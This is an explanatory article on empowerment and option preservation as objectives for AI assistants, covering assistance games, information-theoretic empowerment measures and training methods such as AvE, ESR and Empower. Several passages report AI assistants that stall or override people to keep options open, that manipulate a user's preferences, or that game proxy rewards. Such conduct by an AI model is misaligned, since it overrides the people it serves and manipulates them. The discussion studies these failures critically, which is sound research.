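# Human empowerment and option preservation as objectives for AI assistants

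## What it means for an assistant to expand or preserve a person's options

An assistant designed for human empowerment aims to widen the range of outcomes a person can bring about. Option preservation is the more cautious aim of not narrowing that range. An option here is any outcome the person could bring about, whether or not they would ever choose it. Machine-learning researchers have proposed both objectives as alternatives to the more familiar approach of working out what a person wants and helping them get it.

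Suppose Ruth has a job offer in another city and has to answer by Friday. She has given an AI assistant access to her email. The assistant could ask the employer for two more weeks, apply for other jobs to bring her more offers, accept on her behalf, or do nothing and let the offer lapse.

Asking for two weeks to decide on the offer preserves an option Ruth already has, and finding further offers expands her options. Accepting may get her exactly what she wants if she wants to move, but it closes off other outcomes, probably including keeping her present job and flat. Letting the offer lapse removes an option, which may also be what she wants if she has decided to stay near her father.

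These aims can conflict. An assistant built only to preserve options would never look for a second offer, while one built only to expand them would score better by stalling when Ruth says yes, because signing a contract uses up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) gives a starker example, in which a family that has a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that hinders people from having children for that reason. Stalling need not go on forever, though. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) analyses an assistant that sometimes asks for confirmation before an irreversible step but eventually obeys, since a person whose instructions never take effect cannot reach the goal at all.

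The time horizon also matters. If the other city has many more employers, accepting might leave Ruth with fewer options this month but more in five years.

### States, actions and bits

Economists and computer scientists both use a model called the Markov decision process to describe choices like Ruth's. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out the model in a survey of both fields. A *state* describes everything in the situation that affects what can happen next, for example that the offer is open, three days remain, and the lease runs until March. An *action* is something the person can do in that state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "ask for more time whenever fewer than four days remain." A *reward* is a number that scores an action taken in a state. *Discounting* reduces the value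 of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, a reward of 10 that arrives in two weeks counts as 8.1 today.

The usual problem is to find the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. In symbols, the value of following policy π from state s is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \beta r_1 + \beta^2 r_2 + \beta^3 r_3 + \cdots\,\right]$$

where β is the discount factor, r₀ is the reward in the first period, r₁ the reward in the next and so on, and E stands for the average over everything chance might do.

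Describing someone's options requires only the *probability of reaching a state*, not a reward. For example, we can calculate Ruth's chance of holding two offers without knowing whether she would like the second job. Suppose the employer grants an extension with probability 0.8, and a second offer arrives during the extension with probability 0.5. If the assistant asks for more time, Ruth ends up holding two offers with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it does not ask, and no other employer can decide before Friday, the probability is zero.

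Researchers often measure a range of options in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If Ruth is certain to get whichever of two jobs she chooses, one question settles which she takes, so she has one bit of choice. Four jobs take two questions, and eight take three. In general, k certain outcomes come to log₂ k bits, so a person with only one possible outcome has zero. Heitzig and Potham assign the same figure to a person who can attain any one of k goals without fail. On this scale, going from one offer to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen, and two bad offers count the same as two good ones. The two main formal measures, one based on information theory and the other on the goals a person could attain, differ in how they handle uncertain outcomes and imperfect choices.

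### Inferring what a person wants

The familiar approach, inverse reinforcement learning, takes a record of what someone did and computes a reward function that would make those actions sensible. If Ruth has spent three evenings looking at flats in the other city, it would infer that she probably wants to move.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-player game, now usually called an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises those probabilities as it watches the human. It should never adopt the person's wants as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee, it should fetch them coffee, not want some itself. Because the robot's payoff is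 the person's actual reward, it benefits from learning more about that reward.

A small example from the same paper shows how the game works. A human and a robot make office supplies, and the human goes first, making two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of both. If the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, someone acting as if alone would make two staples. A robot that began with all preferences equally likely would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. Making one of each gives up only 0.02 in the first step and, if the robot infers that the human is nearly indifferent, leads to 50 of both, worth 50. The human therefore does best by acting partly to teach the robot, and an algorithm that treats every action as an expert's best effort will draw the wrong conclusion about the human's preferences.

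For years, assistance games were limited to toy settings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) took them much further and is the strongest recent evidence for inferring goals. Its assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the player wants; earlier studies had fewer than twenty possible goals. A simulated player working alone took about 200 building actions and finished 71% of the house. With the assistant, the simulated player took 158 actions and finished 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player knocked out one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. On the theoretical side, *Provably Optimal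 Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning methods for a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly.

Goal inference works on more than toy problems. But Ruth's decision lacks three features of the Minecraft task: the player has a target house in view, the house stays the same throughout, and each block is either right or wrong.

### Why some researchers would rather not guess

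One reason is that people change their minds. The original assistance game defines the human's reward parameters as static. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how stable people's moral judgments are by asking them which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeating some of the pairs in sessions over up to two weeks. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others just looked noisy. An assistant should follow a real change of mind and ignore a lapse of attention, but it can't tell them apart from the choices alone. Keeping Ruth's offer open is appealing because it serves her whichever way she leans on Thursday.

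An assistant can also change what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then later asks it to order some. If training rewards the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, the best strategy may be to soothe her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly. She ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences come in layers, so what someone wants now may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

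Even unchanging goals can be impossible to read off behaviour. Many different reward functions predict exactly the same actions, as Rawat and Rust explain, and they can then disagree about what the person would do in new circumstances. This ambiguity is partly curable. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can pin down their rewards up to a constant. (Heitzig and Potham cite the same work as a reason to think human goals non-identifiable, which is only half of what it found.)

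The solution, however, depends on knowing how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a "planner", which is whatever turns goals into actions, errors included. They prove that any goal fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Ruth's emails fit a competent person who wants to stay as well as they fit a person who wants to leave and reliably does the opposite of what would get her there. More observation does not help, because the result holds even for an observer who can already predict everything she does. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help either, because the explanation in which she acts against her goal is about as simple as the one in which she is competent. The assistant therefore needs an assumption about human rationality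 that it cannot get from observation.

This objection is weaker in practice than it sounds. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree, and the Minecraft assistant worked with a model of human players learned from human play. The alternatives do not entirely avoid the problem either. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing which goal a person has, but their measure still needs a model of how people would act given each possible goal, including the mistakes they would make. The method of Myers and colleagues requires less, because the assistant only has to observe the person's actions and what follows from them.

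*The Specification Trap* (2025) instead questions whether a person has a utility function at all. An assistance game can represent uncertainty about which one a person has, but it assumes that one exists. If Ruth has no fixed rate of exchange between her career and time with her father, there may be no right answer for the assistant to find.

The remaining worry is what a capable assistant does with a wrong guess about a person's preferences. Suppose it decides that Ruth cares about salary and job title, when she also cares about her commute and about living near her father. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that if a guess leaves out some attributes and always scores more of the listed ones as better, any optimization that settles will leave every omitted attribute at its minimum. Ruth would get an impressive title but the longest commute available.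 The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between a guessed reward and the true one grows as optimization gets stronger.

Optimizing a mistaken guess about how good outcomes are does damage when the error favours the outcomes that optimization selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a guess which overrates every outcome by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimizing it does no damage.

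That caution applies to options too, because a count of options is itself a stand-in. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a small reward for reaching an intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Under some conditions, the agent earns the most reward by staying in that state and never going further. An assistant that kept collecting job offers for Ruth and finding reasons to delay her acceptance would have made this mistake.

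An assistant can also combine the two approaches. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes language-model assistants that write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the programmer, without trying to infer the programmer's goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest an adjustable middle ground, in which the assistant starts by treating all possible goals alike, then gives more weight to those the person's behaviour makes likely. How fast the assistant learns and forgets would determine how far it acts on its guesses.

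### Three accounts of what is good for a person

Helping Ruth get what she wants is the right aim only if getting it is good for her, and philosophers disagree about whether it is. Their theories of well-being (what makes a life go well for the person living it) fall into three main groups.

According to *hedonism*, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of pain. On this view, the move is good for Ruth if it makes her life more pleasant overall, even if she never wanted to go.

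*Desire-satisfaction theories* hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On these theories, the move is good for Ruth if she wants it, though perhaps only if she would still want it if she knew the facts. It doesn't have to make her happier.

*Objective-list theories* hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. The move may be good for Ruth because the work is more worthwhile, or bad because it weakens her closest relationships.

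What an assistant should do can depend on which theory of well-being it follows. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he is not pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to, but becoming a poet would not make him happy, and he would find that he disliked the life. A hedonist would tell the assistant to leave him alone. A desire theorist has to decide whether his wishes before or after the change should count, and someone whose list of goods includes artistic achievement might favour encouraging him.

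A company that gives one assistant to millions of people would rather not decide for them which theory of the good life is true. If the assistant aimed at something all three families of theories endorse, its designers wouldn't have to decide, and users who disagree about the good life could share the same system. Options seem like a candidate, because with more of them Ruth can pick the pleasant life, the one she wants or the worthwhile one. This assumes that she chooses well and that the added outcomes are worth having. Anyone counting options also has to decide which outcomes count as different, and that decision may not be neutral between the theories.

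Before anyone builds an assistant to expand or preserve people's options, they need to know whether having options is good for a person regardless of what well-being consists of, and when an extra option harms the person who gets it.

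## Measuring a person's control over the future in bits

Counting outcomes in bits is simple when a person is certain to get whichever one they choose, but people usually lack that certainty. Two actions can lead to the same result, and one action can lead to several. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure that accounts for both. They were looking for one quantity behind several things that organisms seek, such as sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person. They settled on control over what happens next, which they summarized as the advice to "keep your options open," other things being equal.

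The measure comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to analyse messages sent over unreliable lines. Klyubin and colleagues treat a person's actions as the message and the later state of the world as what arrives at the far end. The more an observer could work out about the actions from that later state alone, the more control the person has.

*Entropy* is the uncertainty about an outcome S before anyone sees it:

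$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

A fair coin has one bit of entropy, four equally likely outcomes have two, and a certain outcome has none. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing the action A reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here H(S | A) is the average entropy of S that remains once the action A is known. If a person's actions change nothing, knowing the action does not reduce the entropy of S, so the mutual information is zero.

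Mutual information depends on how often the person takes each action. *Empowerment* is the highest value that any mix of actions could give, which engineers call the channel capacity. For a person in state s who takes n actions in a row, it is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid s)$$

where Sₙ is the state n steps later. In the original definition, Sₙ covers only what the person can perceive at that point. Many later papers use the state of the world itself.

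### Four doors

Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors that lead to different rooms. If the doors open reliably, the person's choice of door determines which room they end up in, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is highest, at 2 bits, when the person picks each door equally often, so their empowerment is 2 bits. Locking one door reduces it to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their survey *Empowerment* that whenever each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment equals log₂ k, where k is the number of reachable states.

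Now suppose the doors are unreliable. A person who aims at one gets it 70% of the time and ends up at each of the other three 10% of the time. Using all four equally is still the best mix, and H(S) is still 2 bits, but the person's choice no longer settles the outcome. The remaining uncertainty is

$$0.7\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.7} + 3\times 0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36$$

and empowerment falls to 2 − 1.36, or about 0.64 bits.

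So the unreliability lowers the person's score over three times as much as locking one door would. The score also falls below the 1 bit they would get from two reliable doors. That ranking is debatable, because if they are equally likely to want any of the four rooms, the unreliable doors take them to the right one 70% of the time, while two reliable doors do so only half the time. Channel capacity is the highest rate at which someone could send messages almost without error by using the channel many times and correcting for mistakes, but a person deciding whether to move to another city gets one try. Measures based on the goals a person could attain treat such cases differently.

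A person's empowerment depends on what they know as well as on which doors are locked. Suppose the owner of the building shuffles the rooms behind the doors every night. Someone who cannot tell which room is where has zero bits of empowerment, because no choice of door makes any room more likely. With a label on each door, they have 2 bits. Salge and colleagues report the general result that knowing more about the current situation never lowers a person's average empowerment. In this example, an assistant could raise someone's empowerment from zero to 2 bits just by telling them what is behind each door.

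### Robots that protect human empowerment

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) suggested that robots should maintain and increase the empowerment of the people around them. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws forbid robots to harm people, but "harm" is hard to define for a machine. Using empowerment avoids the need to define it, because injury and imprisonment generally lower a person's empowerment and death reduces it to zero.

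In one of their simulations, a laser barrier blocks a person's way, and the robot can stand in the beam without damage. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam so they can pass, and it drops when the robot crowds them. When the robot is too far away to affect the person, its position makes no difference. A robot maximizing this score would go to the beam only when the person was near enough to use the gap.

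Salge and Polani combine this measure of the person's empowerment with two other scores. The first is the robot's own empowerment, which rewards it for keeping itself working. The second is how much the person's actions influence what the robot perceives, which rewards it for staying within reach and responding predictably. These two can conflict, because giving the person more control over where the robot goes leaves the robot with less.

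The robot needs to recognize the person and know what they can do and perceive, but it doesn't need to know what they want. Salge and Polani offer the idea as a rule of thumb rather than a complete ethics for robots, and their evidence comes from small simulations.

Salge and Polani call the time horizon the "central free parameter" of the calculation. A patient under general anaesthetic has no empowerment for the next hour, so a robot that looked only an hour ahead would keep her from having an operation that would let her walk again. Their own example is environmental law, which limits what people may do now to prevent damage later.

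Looking further ahead doesn't always help, though. Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 squares in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Five steps ahead, its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped squares, where it can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the most open, where it can reach 46. One step ahead, a small room scores as high as an open field if its walls are just out of reach. A hundred steps ahead, the agent can get from any square to any other, so every square scores about 6.6 bits and the squares can't be ranked. The calculation also gets harder, because the number of possible move sequences grows from 3,125 for five steps to about 95 trillion for twenty.

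### Scoring what people actually do

Channel capacity gives people credit for the best possible use of their actions, including things they would never do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead uses *effective empowerment*, which is computed from the person's actual behaviour:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

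Here π_H is the person's policy, π_R is the assistant's, and a^H_t is the person's action at time t. The state s⁺ is taken from a randomly drawn later moment, and the discount factor γ sets how far away that moment is on average, which is about ten steps when γ is 0.9. The discount factor also sets how much the person's influence at later times adds to the total. Because the total includes later influence, the assistant has a reason to help the person reach situations where their actions will matter, even if that takes a while.

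*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the capacity "potential empowerment" and defines it as the highest effective empowerment anyone could achieve from a given starting state.

But effective empowerment is low for people who know what they want. Suppose all four doors work, and someone takes the first door 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Their effective empowerment for that choice is about 0.24 bits. If they always take the first door, it is zero, although they get the room they want every time. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes the same point in general: someone who pursues a known goal without randomness adds nothing to a score of this kind. The score makes more sense as an average over many people, or over many days on which one person wants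 different things. If it is measured for a single decisive person, an assistant could raise it by making them less decisive.

Neither version of empowerment measures whether people get what they intended. If someone rewires the hall so that aiming at each door always opens the next one, and aiming at the last opens the first, the capacity is still 2 bits. A person loses nothing once they learn the new arrangement, but until then they walk into the wrong room every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with noticing in 2022 that scrambling the keys of an assistive interface leaves this kind of score unchanged.

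A person's control over the future can be pictured geometrically. Suppose the future has only three possible states. Any set of probabilities for them is a point in a triangle, where each corner means that one state is certain. Each action the person can take gives one point, and mixtures of actions fill in the shape between those points. An assistant that moves an obstacle out of the person's way makes the shape larger.

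Mutual information is the average distance from the person's overall distribution of outcomes to the distributions produced by their separate actions, weighted by how often they take each one:

$$I(A;S) = \sum_a p(a)\, D\big(p(s \mid a)\,\|\,p(s)\big)$$

The distance D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* equates mutual information with the *largest* of these distances, which is correct only if the person chooses actions with the probabilities that achieve capacity. For the person who nearly always takes the first door, each rarely used door is 6.64 bits from the average distribution, while the mutual information is 0.24 bits. For someone who uses all four doors equally, every door is 2 bits away, so the two figures agree. The error doesn't affect the paper's method of training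 assistants, which estimates the average distance.

The standard way to compute capacity, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, equalizes the distances. It starts with all actions equally likely, then shifts probability towards those whose outcomes lie furthest from the current average, and repeats until the score stops rising. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021), cited for the geometric picture, also concerns the mix of actions that maximizes mutual information, but people rarely choose their actions in that mix.

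### A remote control and a passport

Suppose Ruth has a remote control with 1,000 channels and a passport that will get her into 150 countries. If each channel and each country counts as a different outcome, the remote gives her log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of control, and the passport gives her log₂ 150, or about 7.2. An assistant that went by these numbers and could save only one of the two from a fire would save the remote. If it looked only an hour ahead, it would count the passport as zero bits, because Ruth couldn't reach a border in time.

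Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this can happen on any scale. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. The first assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to them. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are eight choices per step and 9 bits over three steps. The second assistant freezes the switches and lets the person attain whichever goal they pursue. This leaves only 13 possible histories (reaching one of four goals at one of three steps, or reaching none), or 3.70 bits. Maximizing empowerment would therefore select the first assistant, which makes every goal unattainable, and adding more switches can make the gap arbitrarily large.

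Klyubin and colleagues recognized that the measure depends on which outcomes count as different. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result if only the page counts, but different results if the feeling in the hands also counts. They also accepted that an animal living in total darkness would keep its eyes if it could make a flash and see it, even if the flash was useless.

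The obvious fix is to describe the world more coarsely. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state to count. If Ruth's assistant ignores the television, the remote is worth 0 bits. If it records only whether the television is on, the remote is worth 1 bit and the passport scores much higher. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) gives the condition under which a coarser description leaves the score unchanged: it must still distinguish the final states that the person's best mix of actions can reach. Merging the channels lowers the remote's score because it breaks that condition.

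Merging channels and countries to a similar degree isn't enough, however. If the designer groups the channels into eight genres and the countries into six continents, the remote still scores higher, at 3 bits to the passport's roughly 2.6. To rank the passport higher, the designer has to decide that two channels differ less than two countries do. Most people would agree, but someone who can't leave the house might not, and the measure doesn't determine which view is right.

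Automatic methods don't remove the need for that judgement. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) shows how maximizing empowerment can lead a system to ignore whatever its actions cannot affect, such as the weather. But Ruth controls the channels, so such a method would still count them. Effective empowerment could give them even more weight relative to travel if she changes channel every evening and travels once a year.

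Effective empowerment has a proven link to getting what one wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* shows that, over a long enough horizon, it sets a minimum for the average reward a person receives. The proof assumes that any state can eventually be reached and that, before anything is known about the person, they are equally likely to want any state. For Ruth, the second assumption would mean that she is as likely to want channel 412 as a month in France. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), which applies the measure to text-based AI agents, uses a similar assumption to connect it to success at tasks.

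An empowerment figure in bits means little without a stated horizon and level of detail. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes this dependence explicit in its definition. Comparisons are safer when the horizon and level of detail stay fixed. Locking one of four reliable doors lowers a person's empowerment under any description that distinguishes the four rooms, whatever the person thinks of them.

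## Training assistants to increase a person's control

Training an assistant to empower a person requires computing the person's empowerment score thousands of times, usually in a world with too many possible futures to list. Researchers therefore use an estimate that takes less computation. The assistant then learns to raise the estimate, even where the estimate is wrong.

### Early estimates: spread and reach

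Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built what they believed was the first assistant trained to increase a person's control that worked with real people, described in *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment). Their program simulates several sequences of random actions from the current state and measures how widely the end points vary. The assistant's reward is its ordinary task reward plus a small weight times this spread.

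The first experiment compared empowerment with goal inference in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and the assistant could move the blocks. When the person started in the centre and the assistant knew that the goal was one of two squares, the person always reached the goal with either method, taking an average of 2.6 steps with goal inference and 4.8 with empowerment. When every square was a possible goal, goal inference succeeded only half the time. The assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal.

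Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but had no information about where the flags were. Participants landed 33% of the time with a copilot trained partly on the spread of random futures, and 17% of the time with one trained only on the game's reward. They also rated their control over the lander higher with the first copilot (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Some players said they had gained stability and lost some sideways control.

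Both copilots earned a reward for successful landings, so the study does not show how a copilot trained only on empowerment would behave. Landing, like signing a contract, uses up options, so when Du and colleagues gave the spread too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

Spread also differs from control. Gusts of wind that pushed the lander around would widen the spread of its futures but reduce the player's control over them. The method assumes that random disturbances are small and similar everywhere.

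*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) removed the need for a simulator. Its helper measures another agent's options by counting the states that agent can reach within a set number of steps, or by estimating the entropy of the agent's later state from observation. In one test, only the helper could hold a door open, by standing on a switch. With a long enough horizon, it learned to do this so the other agent could reach an apple. In another test, the apple lay at the end of a corridor. A helper with a short horizon stood in the entrance and kept the other agent out, because a corridor offers few places to go.

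For harder games, Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded the helper only for the entropy of the other agent's next action. In a foraging game, this helper did about as well as one trained on the other agent's actual reward. In a game of tag, helpers trained this way protected an agent from its pursuers better than helpers trained on that agent's actual reward, perhaps because entropy gave the helpers feedback at every step. But the researchers read the entropy from the program that controlled the agent, which is impossible with a person.

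*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes this approach as simpler than empowerment because it uses only states and ignores actions. But ignoring actions means entropy can rise when a person loses control. In the hall with four doors, if someone always takes the first door and it works, the entropy of the room they end up in is zero. If the doors instead lead to random rooms, the entropy rises to 2 bits even though the person has no control, so a helper trained to increase entropy would make the doors random.

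### Learning which futures follow from a person's actions

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR) that does take actions into account. It estimates effective empowerment, the version based on what the person actually does. It starts from a record of states, the person's actions and the assistant's actions, and trains neural networks to turn parts of that record into three vectors (lists of numbers):

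- φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) represents the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, aᴿ) represents the same situation without the person's action.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

The networks learn by matching. Training takes a batch of N moments, each paired with a later state that really followed it, and rewards the networks for working out which later state belongs to which moment. If xᵢ is the vector for moment i and yⱼ is the vector for later state j, training maximizes

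$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot y_i}}\right]$$

The first term grows when a moment fits its own future better than it fits the other futures in the batch. The second grows when a future fits its own moment better than it fits the other moments. Researchers call this a *contrastive* loss, and the program applies it once with φ as x and once with φ′ as x.

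After enough training, φ · ψ gives the logarithm of how much more likely a later state is, given both actions, than it is in general. φ′ · ψ gives the same figure without knowledge of the person's action. Subtracting one from the other cancels the general likelihood and leaves the assistant's reward:

$$r=(\varphi-\varphi')\cdot\psi\;\approx\;\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s,a^R)}$$

up to a constant that does not affect what the assistant learns. The reward is high when knowing what the person did makes the later state much easier to predict.

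With the four unreliable doors, the person gets the room they aimed at 70% of the time. If they use the doors equally, an observer who did not see which door they chose would give that room a 25% chance. The reward is then log₂(0.7/0.25), or about 1.49 bits. The other 30% of the time, the person gets a different room and the reward is log₂(0.1/0.25), or about −1.32 bits. The average reward is 0.64 bits, which is the mutual information for those doors.

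The program alternates between improving the networks and training the assistant to maximize this reward over time. An assistant that maximized only the immediate reward did much worse than one with a discount factor of 0.9.

On the grid with two blocks, ESR and AvE reached similar scores, although ESR learned more slowly. On harder versions with up to ten blocks, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than a helper that moved at random. The other test used Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players stood in for the person.

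| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens, but reward inference was a weak baseline. A random helper roughly matched reward inference in two kitchens and easily beat it in Cramped Room. The scores therefore don't show that ESR would beat a good goal-inference system, such as the Minecraft assistant.

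In Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant followed the person's lead. It waited for them to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full and finishing that soup might have been quicker.

ESR has not been tried with real people. It needs to observe their actions and learn by trial and error alongside them, which could be slow and annoying. Someone also has to specify whose control it should increase, and helping that person can reduce a bystander's control.

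### What the link to reward guarantees

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a formula for the floor that effective empowerment sets under average reward. Let 𝓔 be effective empowerment and J the reward a person receives, averaged over all the goals they might have. Let β measure how strongly the person favours better actions. For a discount factor close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

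where e is about 2.718. If β is 10 and 𝓔 is 1, for example, the average reward is at least 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof assumes that goals are evenly spread, that every state can be reached, and that the starting point eventually stops mattering, which rules out irreversible steps such as dying. It also assumes that the person understands how the assistant behaves, so the floor does not protect someone who has just encountered the kind of scrambled interface that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues discuss.

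Even where all of this holds, a floor on the average doesn't guarantee a particular person any reward. Suppose one assistant would secure a reward of 0.5 for each of ten equally likely goals, and another would secure 0.6 for nine of them and nothing for the tenth. The second assistant has the higher average, 0.54, but if Ruth has the tenth goal, she gets nothing. Raising the floor also doesn't always raise the average, because the true average may already be well above the floor and can fall while the floor rises.

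*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a related result about how well an agent can adapt to a newly assigned reward. It gives each state a weight and makes the rewards of low-weight states vary more, so splitting a state in two doesn't change the overall distribution of average rewards. This removes one arbitrary effect of how finely the designer divides the world into states. But someone still has to choose the weights, and the guarantee still concerns an average.

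### Stopping where the writer has to decide

AI coding tools often suggest a block of code that starts well and then guesses wrong about what the programmer wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a method, called Empower, that teaches a language model where to stop. Training takes an existing program and picks a random point in it. A language model reads the text before that point and estimates how likely the text that actually follows is. The assistant then learns to write the longest continuation that satisfies

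$$-\log_2 P(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid\text{text so far})<\eta$$

The rule keeps adding tokens (short pieces of text) as long as the probability of the whole continuation stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold the researchers choose.

Suppose a programmer is writing a function to count the prices above some limit, and has typed this much:

```python
def count_high(prices):
    count = 0
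    for i in range(
```

The language model might give the rest of the program these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Next text | Probability | Probability of everything so far | −log₂ of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| `len` | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| `(prices` | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| `)):` | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| `if` | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1.55 |
| `prices[i]` | 0.54 | 0.19 | 2.43 |
| `>` | 0.30 | 0.06 | 4.17 |

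When η is 0.32, the assistant learns to finish the line and stop, so the programmer decides what the loop should do. When η is 4, it also writes `if prices[i]` and stops before the comparison.

The researchers used a setting of 0.32 in their simulations and 4 in their study with people. The first requires the whole continuation to be at least 80% likely, while the second requires only about 6%. The assistant that people tried had therefore learned to continue well past what was obvious.

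Eighteen people took part in that study. Each worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for up to 25 minutes and then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant was a language model trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31%. The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, 38% fewer than the other assistant, which made about 333.

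These results show that people liked the assistant, but not that it gave them more control. Participants still ignored more than nine suggestions in ten, and they apparently accepted fewer in total from Empower (about 17 each, against 21). Its suggestions were also about half as long, so people may simply have liked being interrupted less. The published results do not show whether participants wrote better programs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how real conversations with AI assistants can disempower people, warns that systems optimized for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's empowerment in the long run.

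In the simulations, a second language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. The first version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports that Empower raised this programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. That figure matches only one of the six combinations of assistant and simulated programmer, in which the success rate rose from 9.7% to 28.2%. Across all six, the gain ranges from 31% to 191% and averages about 107%.

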